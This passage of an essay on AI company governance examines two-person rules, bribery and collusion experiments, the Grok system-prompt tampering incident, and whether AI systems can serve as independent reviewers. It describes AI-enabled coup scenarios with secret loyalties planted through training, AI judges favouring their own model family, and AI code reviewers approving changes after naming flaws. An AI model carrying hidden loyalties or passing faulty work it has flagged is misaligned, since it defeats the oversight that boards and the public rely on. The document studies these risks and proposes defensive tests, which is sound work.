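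Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, including rules on sentencing software, and considered the frontier companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design. He rated them all himself, so another analyst might score the close cases differently. His contrast with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, is still useful. The agency can order a recall or withdraw permission to sell a device. Manufacturers' fees pay part of its budget, but a manufacturer that dislikes a decision can't end the agency's access or hire a different regulator.

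A company could copy some of this by contract. It could let its evaluator hold a release for 30 days, and agree not to end the contract during the hold or for a year afterwards unless an arbitrator found misconduct. The company would then suffer from the evaluator's mistakes as well as its own. An evaluator that loses nothing by delay may also ask for too much delay, so the hold should probably be short and expire unless the board or a regulator extends it.

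Companies may accept evaluators but resist their advice. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company accepts embedded evaluators but will not slow its work unless the rest of the industry does too. On that reading, Anthropic has already told its investors that it would reject an evaluator's advice to slow down alone.

### What would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from watching the same people as their dependence changed. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon did this with trial judges in Pennsylvania, who must periodically ask voters to keep them in office. They found that judges gave longer sentences as the vote that could remove them approached, although their office, training and legal duties stayed the same.

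AI companies could allow a similar study. Suppose several evaluators have two-year contracts that end in different months. If they ask for a serious change in 30 of every 100 reviews during the first year and 15 of every 100 during the second, fear of losing the contract is a likely reason. A run of unusually safe models would not explain the drop, because the contracts end at different times. Evaluators might also become less critical because they had made friends in the company, so the study would need some evaluators whose contracts could not be renewed. If their rate stayed at 30 in the second year, the prospect of renewal would be the cause of the drop, and giving each evaluator a single longer term would fix much of the problem.

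Evidence about the bodies at the top would have to come from a few cases. If Anthropic's trust elected a director whom most of the founders opposed, people could see whether the trust's rules stayed in place over the next year. OpenAI could publish who proposed shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, who objected, and whether the committee would have made the final decision. If the record showed that Altman had wanted to go ahead and Kolter's committee had stopped him, and its members still had their seats two years later, much of the sceptics' case against OpenAI's structure would no longer hold.

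## Whether requiring two people prevents error and abuse

Boards and committees decide a few large questions a year, but much of what can go wrong in an AI company happens between their meetings, when an engineer edits a model's instructions or a tester deletes a log. Companies try to control such acts with separation of duty, a rule that no single person may complete all the steps of a sensitive action. Banks and armies have long used a version called the two-man rule. The computer scientist Roger Needham remarked in 1973 that one mistake or one disloyal employee is not enough to open a lock that needs two keys.

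Supporters of the rule expect a second person to catch honest errors and refuse to join in dishonest acts. Sceptics think the second person will often sign without looking, or will want a share of the gains. The evidence on how pairs of people behave supports the rule less than its wide use suggests.

### Counting who can do what

Clark and Wilson (1987) argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that businesses worry less about who can read their records than about whether the records are right. Their standard example is buying goods, which involves placing the order, matching the invoice to it, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorising the payment. A clerk who did all four could pay a friend's firm for goods that never existed. A computer can check that the four records agree but not that the goods arrived, so Clark and Wilson wanted different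 people to vouch for different steps. Similarly, the log of a safety test can be consistent and still leave out a hint that the tester gave the model.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri define separation of duty precisely in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. If an action requires n different permissions, no group of fewer than k people may hold all n between them, where k is a chosen number from 2 to n.

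In one example, putting a changed model into use requires four permissions: to change the model, record its test results, approve the release and deploy it. Ana can change and record, Ben can record and approve, and Cho can deploy. Ana and Ben cannot deploy, Ana and Cho cannot approve, and Ben and Cho cannot change the model. Since no pair has all four permissions, at least three people are needed, and the rule holds for k = 3.

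Then Cho goes on holiday and the company lets Ana deploy as well. Ana and Ben now hold all four permissions between them, so the rule fails for k = 3. It still holds for k = 2, because Ana cannot approve and Ben can neither change nor deploy. The company has gone from needing three people to needing two, and whoever gave Ana the extra permission may not have noticed, because the effect depends on the permissions Ben already had.

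A rule requiring at least k people can also leave one person with two powers that should be separate. If Dan could change and approve, Eve could record and Cho could deploy, the action would still take three people, but Dan would be approving his own work. Li and colleagues address this by adding a second rule that stops one person from holding both powers. In the purchasing example, at least three people must take part overall, and nobody who can order goods may also authorise payment for them.

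The definition doesn't cover who manages whom. If Ana is Ben's boss and can dismiss him, the count stays the same, though Ben's approval may be a much weaker check. The definition does, however, rule out one problem with hierarchy. Some software automatically gives a senior role all the permissions of the roles below it, so a department head might hold all four herself, and the rule would then fail even for k = 2. But if she holds none of them and tells Ana, Ben and Cho what to do, the rule holds for k = 3 even though one person made the decision.

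A computer can easily check the rule when k is small. For k = 2, it checks each employee's permissions. For k = 3, it checks every pair of employees, or 499,500 pairs in a company of 1,000 people. For k = 5, it might have to check about 41 billion groups of four. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is one for which nobody knows a reliably fast method.

A simpler way is to list roles that nobody may combine, such as engineer and approver. Software can check this one person at a time. This is an incompatibility rule, like those for legislators and judges, and Li and colleagues warn against confusing the rule with the goal it serves. If an administrator later adds the approval permission to the engineer's role, every engineer can approve her own changes without breaking the rule. Constitutions that bar people from holding two named offices have the same weakness, because an office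 can gain new powers without changing its name.

### Never both roles, or never both on one case

A static rule forbids Ana from holding permission both to make changes and to approve them at the same time. A dynamic rule lets her hold both permissions but stops her from approving her own changes. Kuhn, another computer scientist who worked on these rules, describes the choice as whether the system refuses when an administrator assigns the role or when the employee tries to use it.

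The static rule corresponds to incompatibility of offices, and the dynamic rule to recusal. The American restriction on agency lawyers is dynamic because it applies case by case, as did Lord Irvine's promise to avoid certain cases. A judge has to notice and admit her own conflict, but software can enforce a dynamic rule without Ana's cooperation. A release system can look up who wrote the change and refuse Ana's approval if she wrote it.

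To enforce a two-person rule, the system needs a record of who did what on each case. Some systems only prevent people from using two conflicting roles in the same login session. Li and colleagues point out that this achieves very little, because one person can make a change, log out, log in again as an approver and approve it.

Static rules can also fail when someone changes jobs. Suppose Bob orders goods on Monday, gives up his ordering permission on Tuesday when he moves to the finance department, and authorises payment for his own order on Wednesday. A static rule allows this because he never held both permissions at once. A company can close this gap by making Bob finish or hand over his open orders before he moves, or by keeping a record of them and adding a dynamic rule that uses it. German company law leaves a similar gap when a supervisory director fills in as a manager.

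Dynamic rules suit small organisations because they let the same few experts do different jobs on different cases. Nash and Poland, who worked for a British security firm, described one such rule from commercial practice. But these rules also let people trade favours. If Ana and Ben both write and approve changes, Ana can approve Ben's work without checking it properly and expect him to do the same for her. She would have less to offer him if he only reviewed changes.

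### Two officials and one bribe

If two people decided independently, giving each a veto could only reduce corruption. Two officials who would each accept a bribe one time in four would both accept only one time in sixteen.

Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the requirement that two people take part, commonly called the four-eyes principle, with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A player in the role of a firm could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted then chose whether to do the firm a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, gave the firm 16 and cost the public 24. The public's losses fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

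In some versions of the game, two officials had to decide together. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If they still didn't agree after that, the honest choice won, so either official could block the deal by continuing to say no.

Pairs of officials completed corrupt deals more often than officials who decided alone, even when the pair had to split the bribe. Officials who decided alone completed a corrupt deal in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for pairs in which each official received the full bribe and 42 per cent for pairs that split it.

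When pairs disagreed at first about returning the favour, the honest official could have stopped every deal, yet 73 per cent went through when both officials got the full bribe and 53 per cent when they shared it. The pairs' messages may explain this. Only about 12 per cent of the 132 statements mentioned harm to other people, while 56 per cent were about keeping the firm's money coming, either by rewarding the firm now or by holding out for more. Pairs were also more likely than single officials to return the favour when the bribe was large. Schickora concludes that pairs were better than single officials at working out how to profit.

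This is good evidence that a veto can fail even when an official would lose only the bribe by using it. It is weaker evidence about Ana and Ben. The officials made the same decision together, whereas separation of duty usually gives people different steps, and Schickora's pairs could persuade each other before deciding. The sums were also small, with earnings averaging about 14 euros, and nobody had to worry that a colleague would report them to the police or an employer.

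Talking may not be the whole explanation. In a student seminar paper from the University of Passau, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who could not and found no significant difference. The effect also seems to depend on which side of the deal has two people. Requiring two people on the briber's side made no difference in a single round, but reduced bribes when the players met repeatedly.

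### Lying with a partner

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) describes an experiment in which two people could cheat together without a third person offering a bribe. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number to the second, who then rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the two reports matched, each player received that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid 6 euros each. Otherwise neither received anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

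Honest pairs would match about one time in six, or 16.7 per cent. The 20 pairs in the main version reported matches 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who rolled both dice alone. So most of the dishonesty would have happened without a partner, but having one increased it considerably. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds, making no attempt to look honest. They included all five whose partner reported a six every time, and five of the other fifteen.

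Weisel and Shalvi then paid the second player a fixed 1 euro per round, whatever he reported, and matches fell to about 42 per cent. Giving the first player the fixed euro instead had nearly the same effect, even though the second player decided whether the numbers matched. Fixing one player's pay removed about half of the matches, though some second players evidently still lied just to help their partners. A later experiment in Britain with 236 participants again found more lying when both players profited than when the second player's pay was fixed.

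The second player in this game couldn't see the first die, had no duty to check it, and earned nothing by disagreeing, so the experiment is a poor test of inspection. It does give fairly good reason to worry about bonuses. A company that pays its engineers and reviewers a bonus only if a model launches on time creates incentives close to those in the main version of the game.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, pooled 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants. Groups lied more when they could earn more money and less when their lies hurt a third party. Participants lied more when their partners did, and lying increased in later rounds. Groups that made one joint decision were more dishonest than groups whose members reported separately, which mildly supports rules that give each person a separate step. The pooled results did not support the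 prediction that larger groups lie more.

The experiments also did not confirm that equal pay is especially dangerous. On average, whether group members earned the same amount from a lie made no clear difference. This weakens the case for treating fixed pay as a cure, but the experiments differ so much that an effect in one kind of task could disappear in the average. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) criticized a different review of dishonesty experiments for this problem in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada. They argued that even studies in which people privately flip a coin and report the result can be too different to average.

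### When a partner restrains and when he joins in

All the experiments in the review by Leib and colleagues left out detection and punishment, because the researchers wanted to see what people do when they have nothing to fear. The experiments therefore don't test much of the case for separation of duty. An engineer who wants to tamper with a model has to ask a colleague for help, and the colleague may report the request. In the laboratory, the experimenter has already paired the participants and told both of them how to profit. The results mostly show what happens after someone has found a willing or persuadable partner, and provide little evidence about how many people would never dare to ask.

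A second person should therefore be most useful against one employee with a motive that colleagues do not share, such as a grudge or a political cause. He is least useful when the whole team gains from the same breach, for example by leaving hinted cases out of a test so that everyone can launch before a rival. The reviewer may even think he is being helpful rather than colluding.

Reviewers can also gain socially from being lenient. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023), participants reported their own performance and could cheat for money, while a leader chose how often to check. Participants saw leaders who checked less as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. This held when cheating benefited both sides, but not when it came at the leader's expense. In a friendly team, colleagues may therefore trust a strict reviewer less,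 and no rule about permissions can prevent this. One remedy is to assign reviewers at random from a large pool, so Ana cannot choose Ben and does not know who will review her next change.

Leib, writing in *Scientific American*, suggested forgiving people who report a breach they took part in. This would make recruiting a partner riskier, because the partner could later confess without ruining himself. She also suggested drawing attention to the harm that lies do, since groups in the experiments were more honest when they believed others would suffer. A reviewer who has to write down who might be hurt by a bad release, such as a hospital, would at least have to think about that harm before approving it.

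Honest mistakes are a different problem. Suppose 1,000 faulty changes reach review, and in 200 of them the fault does not appear in the test log. A reviewer who reads the log misses all 200, plus one in ten of the other 800, or 280 in total. If a second reviewer reads the same log independently, 208 get past both. A third reduces that only to about 201. The second reviewer is worth having, but after that the company would do better to give someone different evidence, such as access to the model itself, than to add more readers of the same log.

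Even the figure of 208 holds only if each reviewer works as hard as he would alone. If Ben and Cho each assume that the other will read the change carefully, two reviewers may give less protection than one working alone.

### The change to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on his social network X. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

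xAI already had a review procedure for such changes. Its statement, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), said that the procedure "was circumvented in this incident". The company restored the earlier prompt and said the change had violated its policies and values. It did not say who was responsible, as the technology site Neowin pointed out.

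"Circumvented" could describe several failures. An employee may have had the technical ability to put a new prompt into use without anyone's approval. A reviewer may have approved the change without reading it, or because he agreed with it. Someone may have used a colleague's account. xAI didn't specify in its statement which of these happened, but the word fits the first possibility best. If that is what happened, then xAI's rule required two people but its software let one person make the change, so the incident isn't evidence of whether a second person would have objected. In Li and colleagues' terms, the company had included approval among the n permissions, although the action could be completed without it.

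xAI promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. If software enforces them, they deal directly with that failure. They would do less about a reviewer who approved the change because he liked it, and very little about an order from a superior who could dismiss him.

The company's other two measures rely on detection. It promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems miss, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. Readers could see, for instance, that xAI had told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", as Newsday reported. Members of the public have no launch bonus and no reason to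 please an xAI employee, so they are harder to recruit into misconduct than a colleague. But they can review only what the company publishes, and someone who can change the live prompt without permission may also be able to leave the public copy unchanged.

In February 2025, xAI blamed an earlier unauthorised change on a former OpenAI employee who had joined the company, according to The Decoder. One such incident might be the fault of a reckless employee, but when a second follows within three months, the company's controls deserve at least as much of the blame, because requiring two people is meant to prevent one reckless employee from doing harm.

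### What workplaces could measure

Schickora wrote in 2011 that he could find no empirical evidence for the four-eyes principle, although anti-corruption bodies routinely recommended it. Later experiments do not provide that evidence for workplaces. The only task that Leib and colleagues label a field study involved 97 pairs of restaurant diners who received too much change and could return it or keep it. The diners had no duty to check each other, and keeping the money did not involve deceiving an employer or risking their careers.

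The missing evidence is a comparison of the same sensitive action with one approver and with two in real organisations. AI companies could collect it fairly easily, because their software already records who changed and approved what. A company could introduce a second approval in half its teams in January and in the rest in July, and plant harmless faults in the changes that reviewers see. Suppose single reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted faults. Two reviewers working independently should catch 91. If they catch only 74, most of the second reviews are a formality. The company should also count how often staff use emergency procedures to skip review, because requiring a second approval protects very little if staff bypass it every week.

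Abuse is harder to test, since few people tamper with models and those who do try to hide it. The company could warn staff that it will run tests, then have an employee ask colleagues to approve a change that plainly breaks the rules. Half of those colleagues might have a bonus tied to the launch and the other half a fixed salary. The company should record how many colleagues report the request as well as how many refuse it. If each colleague independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing and nobody reports the request, an employee who asks ten of them has about a 65 per cent chance of finding a partner.

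## Whether AI systems can serve as separate officials

In the imaginary company, an executive who wanted to hide the 7 break-ins would need dozens of testers to stay silent, but she might not need anyone to stay silent if AI systems ran the tests, kept the logs and wrote the review.

The company could keep its five departments and add a rule that no AI system may work for more than one of them. The rule's effect would depend on whom the systems obey, who can change them, and whether they make the same mistakes.

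### Why leaders have needed other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who sometimes refuse orders they think illegal or wrong. AI systems that could do all this work would remove that restraint. The paper is mainly about people who might seize control of a country, but one of its scenarios starts inside an AI company, where a chief executive replaces her staff with systems that obey her.

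One of the three dangers in the argument is singular loyalty, where the AI staff openly take orders from one person. Suppose the company instructs its review system to accept the chief executive's reading of the policy. If she decides that hinted cases don't count, the system passes the model, and an auditor who reads the instruction can see why.

A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the company while it works for somebody else. It might apply the policy correctly to every model except the one the chief executive cares about. The auditor would find nothing wrong with its instructions, because the loyalty comes from its training.

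If only the chief executive can use the company's strongest model, she can plan, persuade and write code better than anyone who might check her. This is true even if the model has no loyalty to her and would help the board just as well if the board could use it.

Openly obedient research systems could build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to the generation after, without any human engineer knowing. Forethought gives the example of an engineering system that follows any legal instruction. It might comply with an order to insert a secret loyalty, because there may be no law against it.

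This assumes AI systems much more capable than those of 2025, and Forethought expects public pressure for systems that follow the law as well as their leaders' orders. It is also less clear who would gain from automation inside a company. At OpenAI in November 2023, the staff's threat to leave helped the chief executive defeat the board. If AI systems had done most of the work, that threat would have been weaker, and the directors might have been able to uphold their decision and keep the company running. Automation therefore favours whoever controls the systems, which could be the board, but only if the company has given it its own means of control.

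### How much of the work models already do

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" to mean making an AI system available only inside the company that developed it. A company's most advanced systems are available internally first, possibly with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and much of their value lies in speeding up AI research. Stix and colleagues found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, but concluded that the word "deploy" could cover internal use in most of the more than 20 American and European legal texts they examined.

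AI was reportedly generating more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

An AI system can write most of the code while making few of the decisions, so Anthropic also tried to measure how much of the work Claude directs. It reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had a system that could do research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

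The companies reported these figures themselves, and companies that sell AI have a reason to report large ones. Judging by the figures, leaders still seem to need many people, but for a shrinking share of the work.

Stix and colleagues propose that companies write rules on who may use which internal system and for what purposes. An oversight board and a separate team would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules. This would put people between the chief executive and her AI staff, though she could weaken both bodies if she had the power to dismiss their members.

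### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

Even if nobody abuses the AI staff, a second reviewer should catch some of the first one's mistakes. How many it catches depends on how often the two reviewers miss the same things.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability 0.2. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If their misses have correlation r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, the probability is 0.04 + 0.16r. (The 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, the variance of one reviewer's misses.)

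If two reviewers each miss 200 of 1,000 faults, the number they both miss depends on r, the correlation between their misses. They both miss 40 faults if r is 0, 120 if r is 0.5, and all 200 if r is 1. When r is 0.5, the second reviewer misses 20 per cent of all faults but 60 per cent of those the first one missed. A separation-of-duty rule based only on the number of reviewers would not distinguish between these cases.

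Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation by asking AI models which of two answers was better and comparing their choices with trusted labels. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three rival developers, had an average correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. At 0.56, the two reviewers in the example would both miss about 130 of the 1,000 faults.

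Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven families (lines of related models). The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. By a standard formula, their nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

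Some of these shared errors may reflect disputed questions, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, and those people disagreed on many items. But on items where at least 80 per cent agreed, the nine models together were still worth fewer than three independent votes. The result is less certain to hold for reviewing code or safety tests, because those tasks don't consist of choosing among a few fixed answers.

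People share errors too, but Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators were about twice as independent as the models, assuming the annotators were interchangeable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cited typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting errors differ from missed faults, so these correlations don't belong in the formula above. They still suggest that a company replacing two people with two models will probably lose some independence.

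### What makes two AI systems separate?

A company could try to separate two AI systems by giving them different instructions, weights or developers, or by putting different people in control of them.

Giving AI reviewers different instructions is the easiest way to separate them and seems to achieve the least. Hossain and colleagues found that, on their main dataset, judges given two different styles of prompt shared errors just as much as judges given the same style. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found no statistically significant improvement when a model reviewed its own work in a fresh session rather than in the original conversation. Instructions might help more if they directed reviewers to different evidence.

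AI systems with different weights are somewhat less likely to share errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where AI judges checked product labels for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Small differences in training reduce the correlation less. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their random starting point, and the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

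Buying models from different developers does not guarantee independent reviewers. Kohli's most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60, while pairs from the same company averaged about 0.44. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of developer. A company that picks the best model from each of two developers may therefore get two reviewers that tend to make the same mistakes.

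Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of frontier models and those of smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The average correlation was only 0.07. But the smaller models were wrong 34 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the frontier models. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that two frontier models would both be wrong in about 55 of 1,000 cases, and a mixed pair in about 48. The mixed pair would disagree in about 350 cases, compared with 110 for the frontier pair, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement.

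Song's experiment is closer to what a reviewer does. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by another developer's model together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 per cent. The mixed pair of reviews didn't clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the outside model may simply have been better at finding errors. Song also couldn't verify some records of the original model's reviews.

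*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests another reason why results differ. GPT-5.5 improved its code by reviewing it, but Claude Opus 4.7 gained little. Opus had spent more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 on each task, so perhaps it had already caught most of what a reviewer could find.

None of these studies measured who controls the models. Two systems could come from different developers and make unrelated mistakes while one administrator writes the instructions for both. That administrator could change the reviewer's verdicts without a dismissal that would make colleagues curious. For a company worried about abuse, shared control matters more than shared errors, which matter most when the concern is honest mistakes. An incompatibility rule for AI staff should therefore apply to people, so that nobody who can alter the system that writes changes can also alter the one that reviews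 them.

### Models that favour similar models

A reviewer can notice a fault and still be too generous. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models. No model judged its own answers, but each family's judge gave its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from the other families did. The judges were assessing the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found more generally that every judge tested gave higher scores to models that resembled it.

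Removing the author's name from the file may do little to stop AI judges from favouring their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), medical AI judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tended to favour text they could easily predict, which would explain why hiding names has so little effect.

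This favouritism may not appear everywhere. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong tendency for judges to favour their own model family. A bias of a few points matters only in close cases. It shouldn't affect a count of break-ins, but it could affect a judgement about whether hinted cases count.

AI reviewers also sometimes approve work after describing what is wrong with it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews the model named a specific problem with how the code worked and approved the change anyway, while in 106 it raised no concern. The study did not establish why. A company could reduce the damage by having one system list the problems and a person or another system decide whether they are serious enough to block the change.

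### Reviews that no company could staff with people

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can check work nobody would otherwise look at. Suppose a company makes 5,000 changes a day and a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing every change once would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. The company might instead select one change in ten and have two people check each of those.

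If the changes contain 1,000 faults, the two people see about 100 of them. If each independently misses 20 per cent of those, together they catch 96. Two AI reviewers with the same miss rate, and a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would read every change and catch 880. Even if they always missed the same faults, they would catch 800. On these assumptions, reading every change affects the number of faults caught far more than the reviewers' independence does.

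AI reviewers don't have a bonus that depends on the launch or a friend on the engineering team. The company can also test them every night by planting faults in the work they review, which human reviewers would soon notice and resent.

But their misses will probably follow a pattern. If both systems overlook a certain kind of fault, they will overlook it every day, and an employee who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. People should therefore spend part of their time checking changes that all the AI reviewers approved.

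The company also has to decide what to do when AI reviewers disagree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, the best single model on 90.5 per cent, and at least one of the 15 on 98.4 per cent. A majority vote discards a correct answer when only a minority gives it. Sending every disagreement to a person would preserve that answer, but might take more time than the company has.

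Forethought proposes that AI systems should also refuse improper orders. They would follow the law, refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or insert secret loyalties into AI systems, and alert independent people if asked to help with a coup. A system that reliably did this might refuse orders that a human official would obey for fear of losing their job.

Copies of one model will tend to refuse or obey together. If an order has to pass through 20 officials, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one will refuse. Twenty copies of a model with the same chance of refusing might give almost no more protection than one copy. Good training could raise the chance of refusal to nearly 100 per cent, but whoever controls the training could lower it to nearly zero for every copy at once. A leader who wanted obedient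 human officials would have to persuade or replace them one by one.

Forethought admits that such rules are hard to write. The law may be unclear, and in a constitutional crisis authorities may disagree about what is legal. A leader could also use AI to draft a convincing excuse for an illegal order.

Another proposal is to use several suppliers, which Forethought recommends for military AI. A company could similarly obtain its review system from a rival developer. The rival's model might make many of the same errors as the company's own, but the company's chief executive could not retrain it. She could still end the contract, and would probably hesitate to show an unreleased model to a competitor. Forethought also warns that several suppliers offer little protection if they all built their systems with the same developer's AI.

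Even after AI can do all the work of developing new models, different human teams should still control different stages. This seems more practical than recreating a whole department's independence in software, because a few people with real control could preserve much of the restraint that a large staff once provided.

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, goes further and would move the judging of AI systems outside the company. Sawaf argues that self-governance is a contradiction, just as a football team cannot referee its own match. The outside judging system would stay connected to the company's AI while the AI ran, so it would still have access.

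This claim is too strong in general, since internal auditors sometimes find real faults and OpenAI's safety committee has reportedly delayed models. But the argument is stronger for AI reviewers than for human ones, because a company that controls an AI reviewer's instructions can change its judgement directly. Moving the reviewer outside the company would help only if the company also lost the power to alter it.

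### Planted faults and improper orders

A company could measure fairly cheaply how independent its reviewers are by planting 1,000 faults and giving them to several pairs of reviewers: two people, two copies of one model, two models from different developers, and a person and a model. If each reviewer in a pair misses 200 faults and both miss the same 72, the formula gives a correlation of 0.2. If the correlation were much lower for a person and a model than for any two models, the company would have a good reason to keep one human reviewer, even if each model were a better reviewer than the person.

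Loyalty needs a different test, which an outside examiner could run with the board's permission. The examiner would use the chief executive's account to order staff and AI systems to remove the hinted cases from a test report, and then try to change the review system's instructions. The examiner would record which people and systems refused, who reported the order, and how many people had to cooperate before it took effect.

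If the order could take effect without anyone's cooperation, five AI departments would restrain the chief executive no more than one assistant would. If it still needed three people she could not dismiss, much of the old restraint would remain. If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right, the number of people needed will fall as AI does more of the work, unless companies deliberately prevent it. A company could test that prediction by repeating the exercise every year and publishing the result alongside the share of its code that AI writes.
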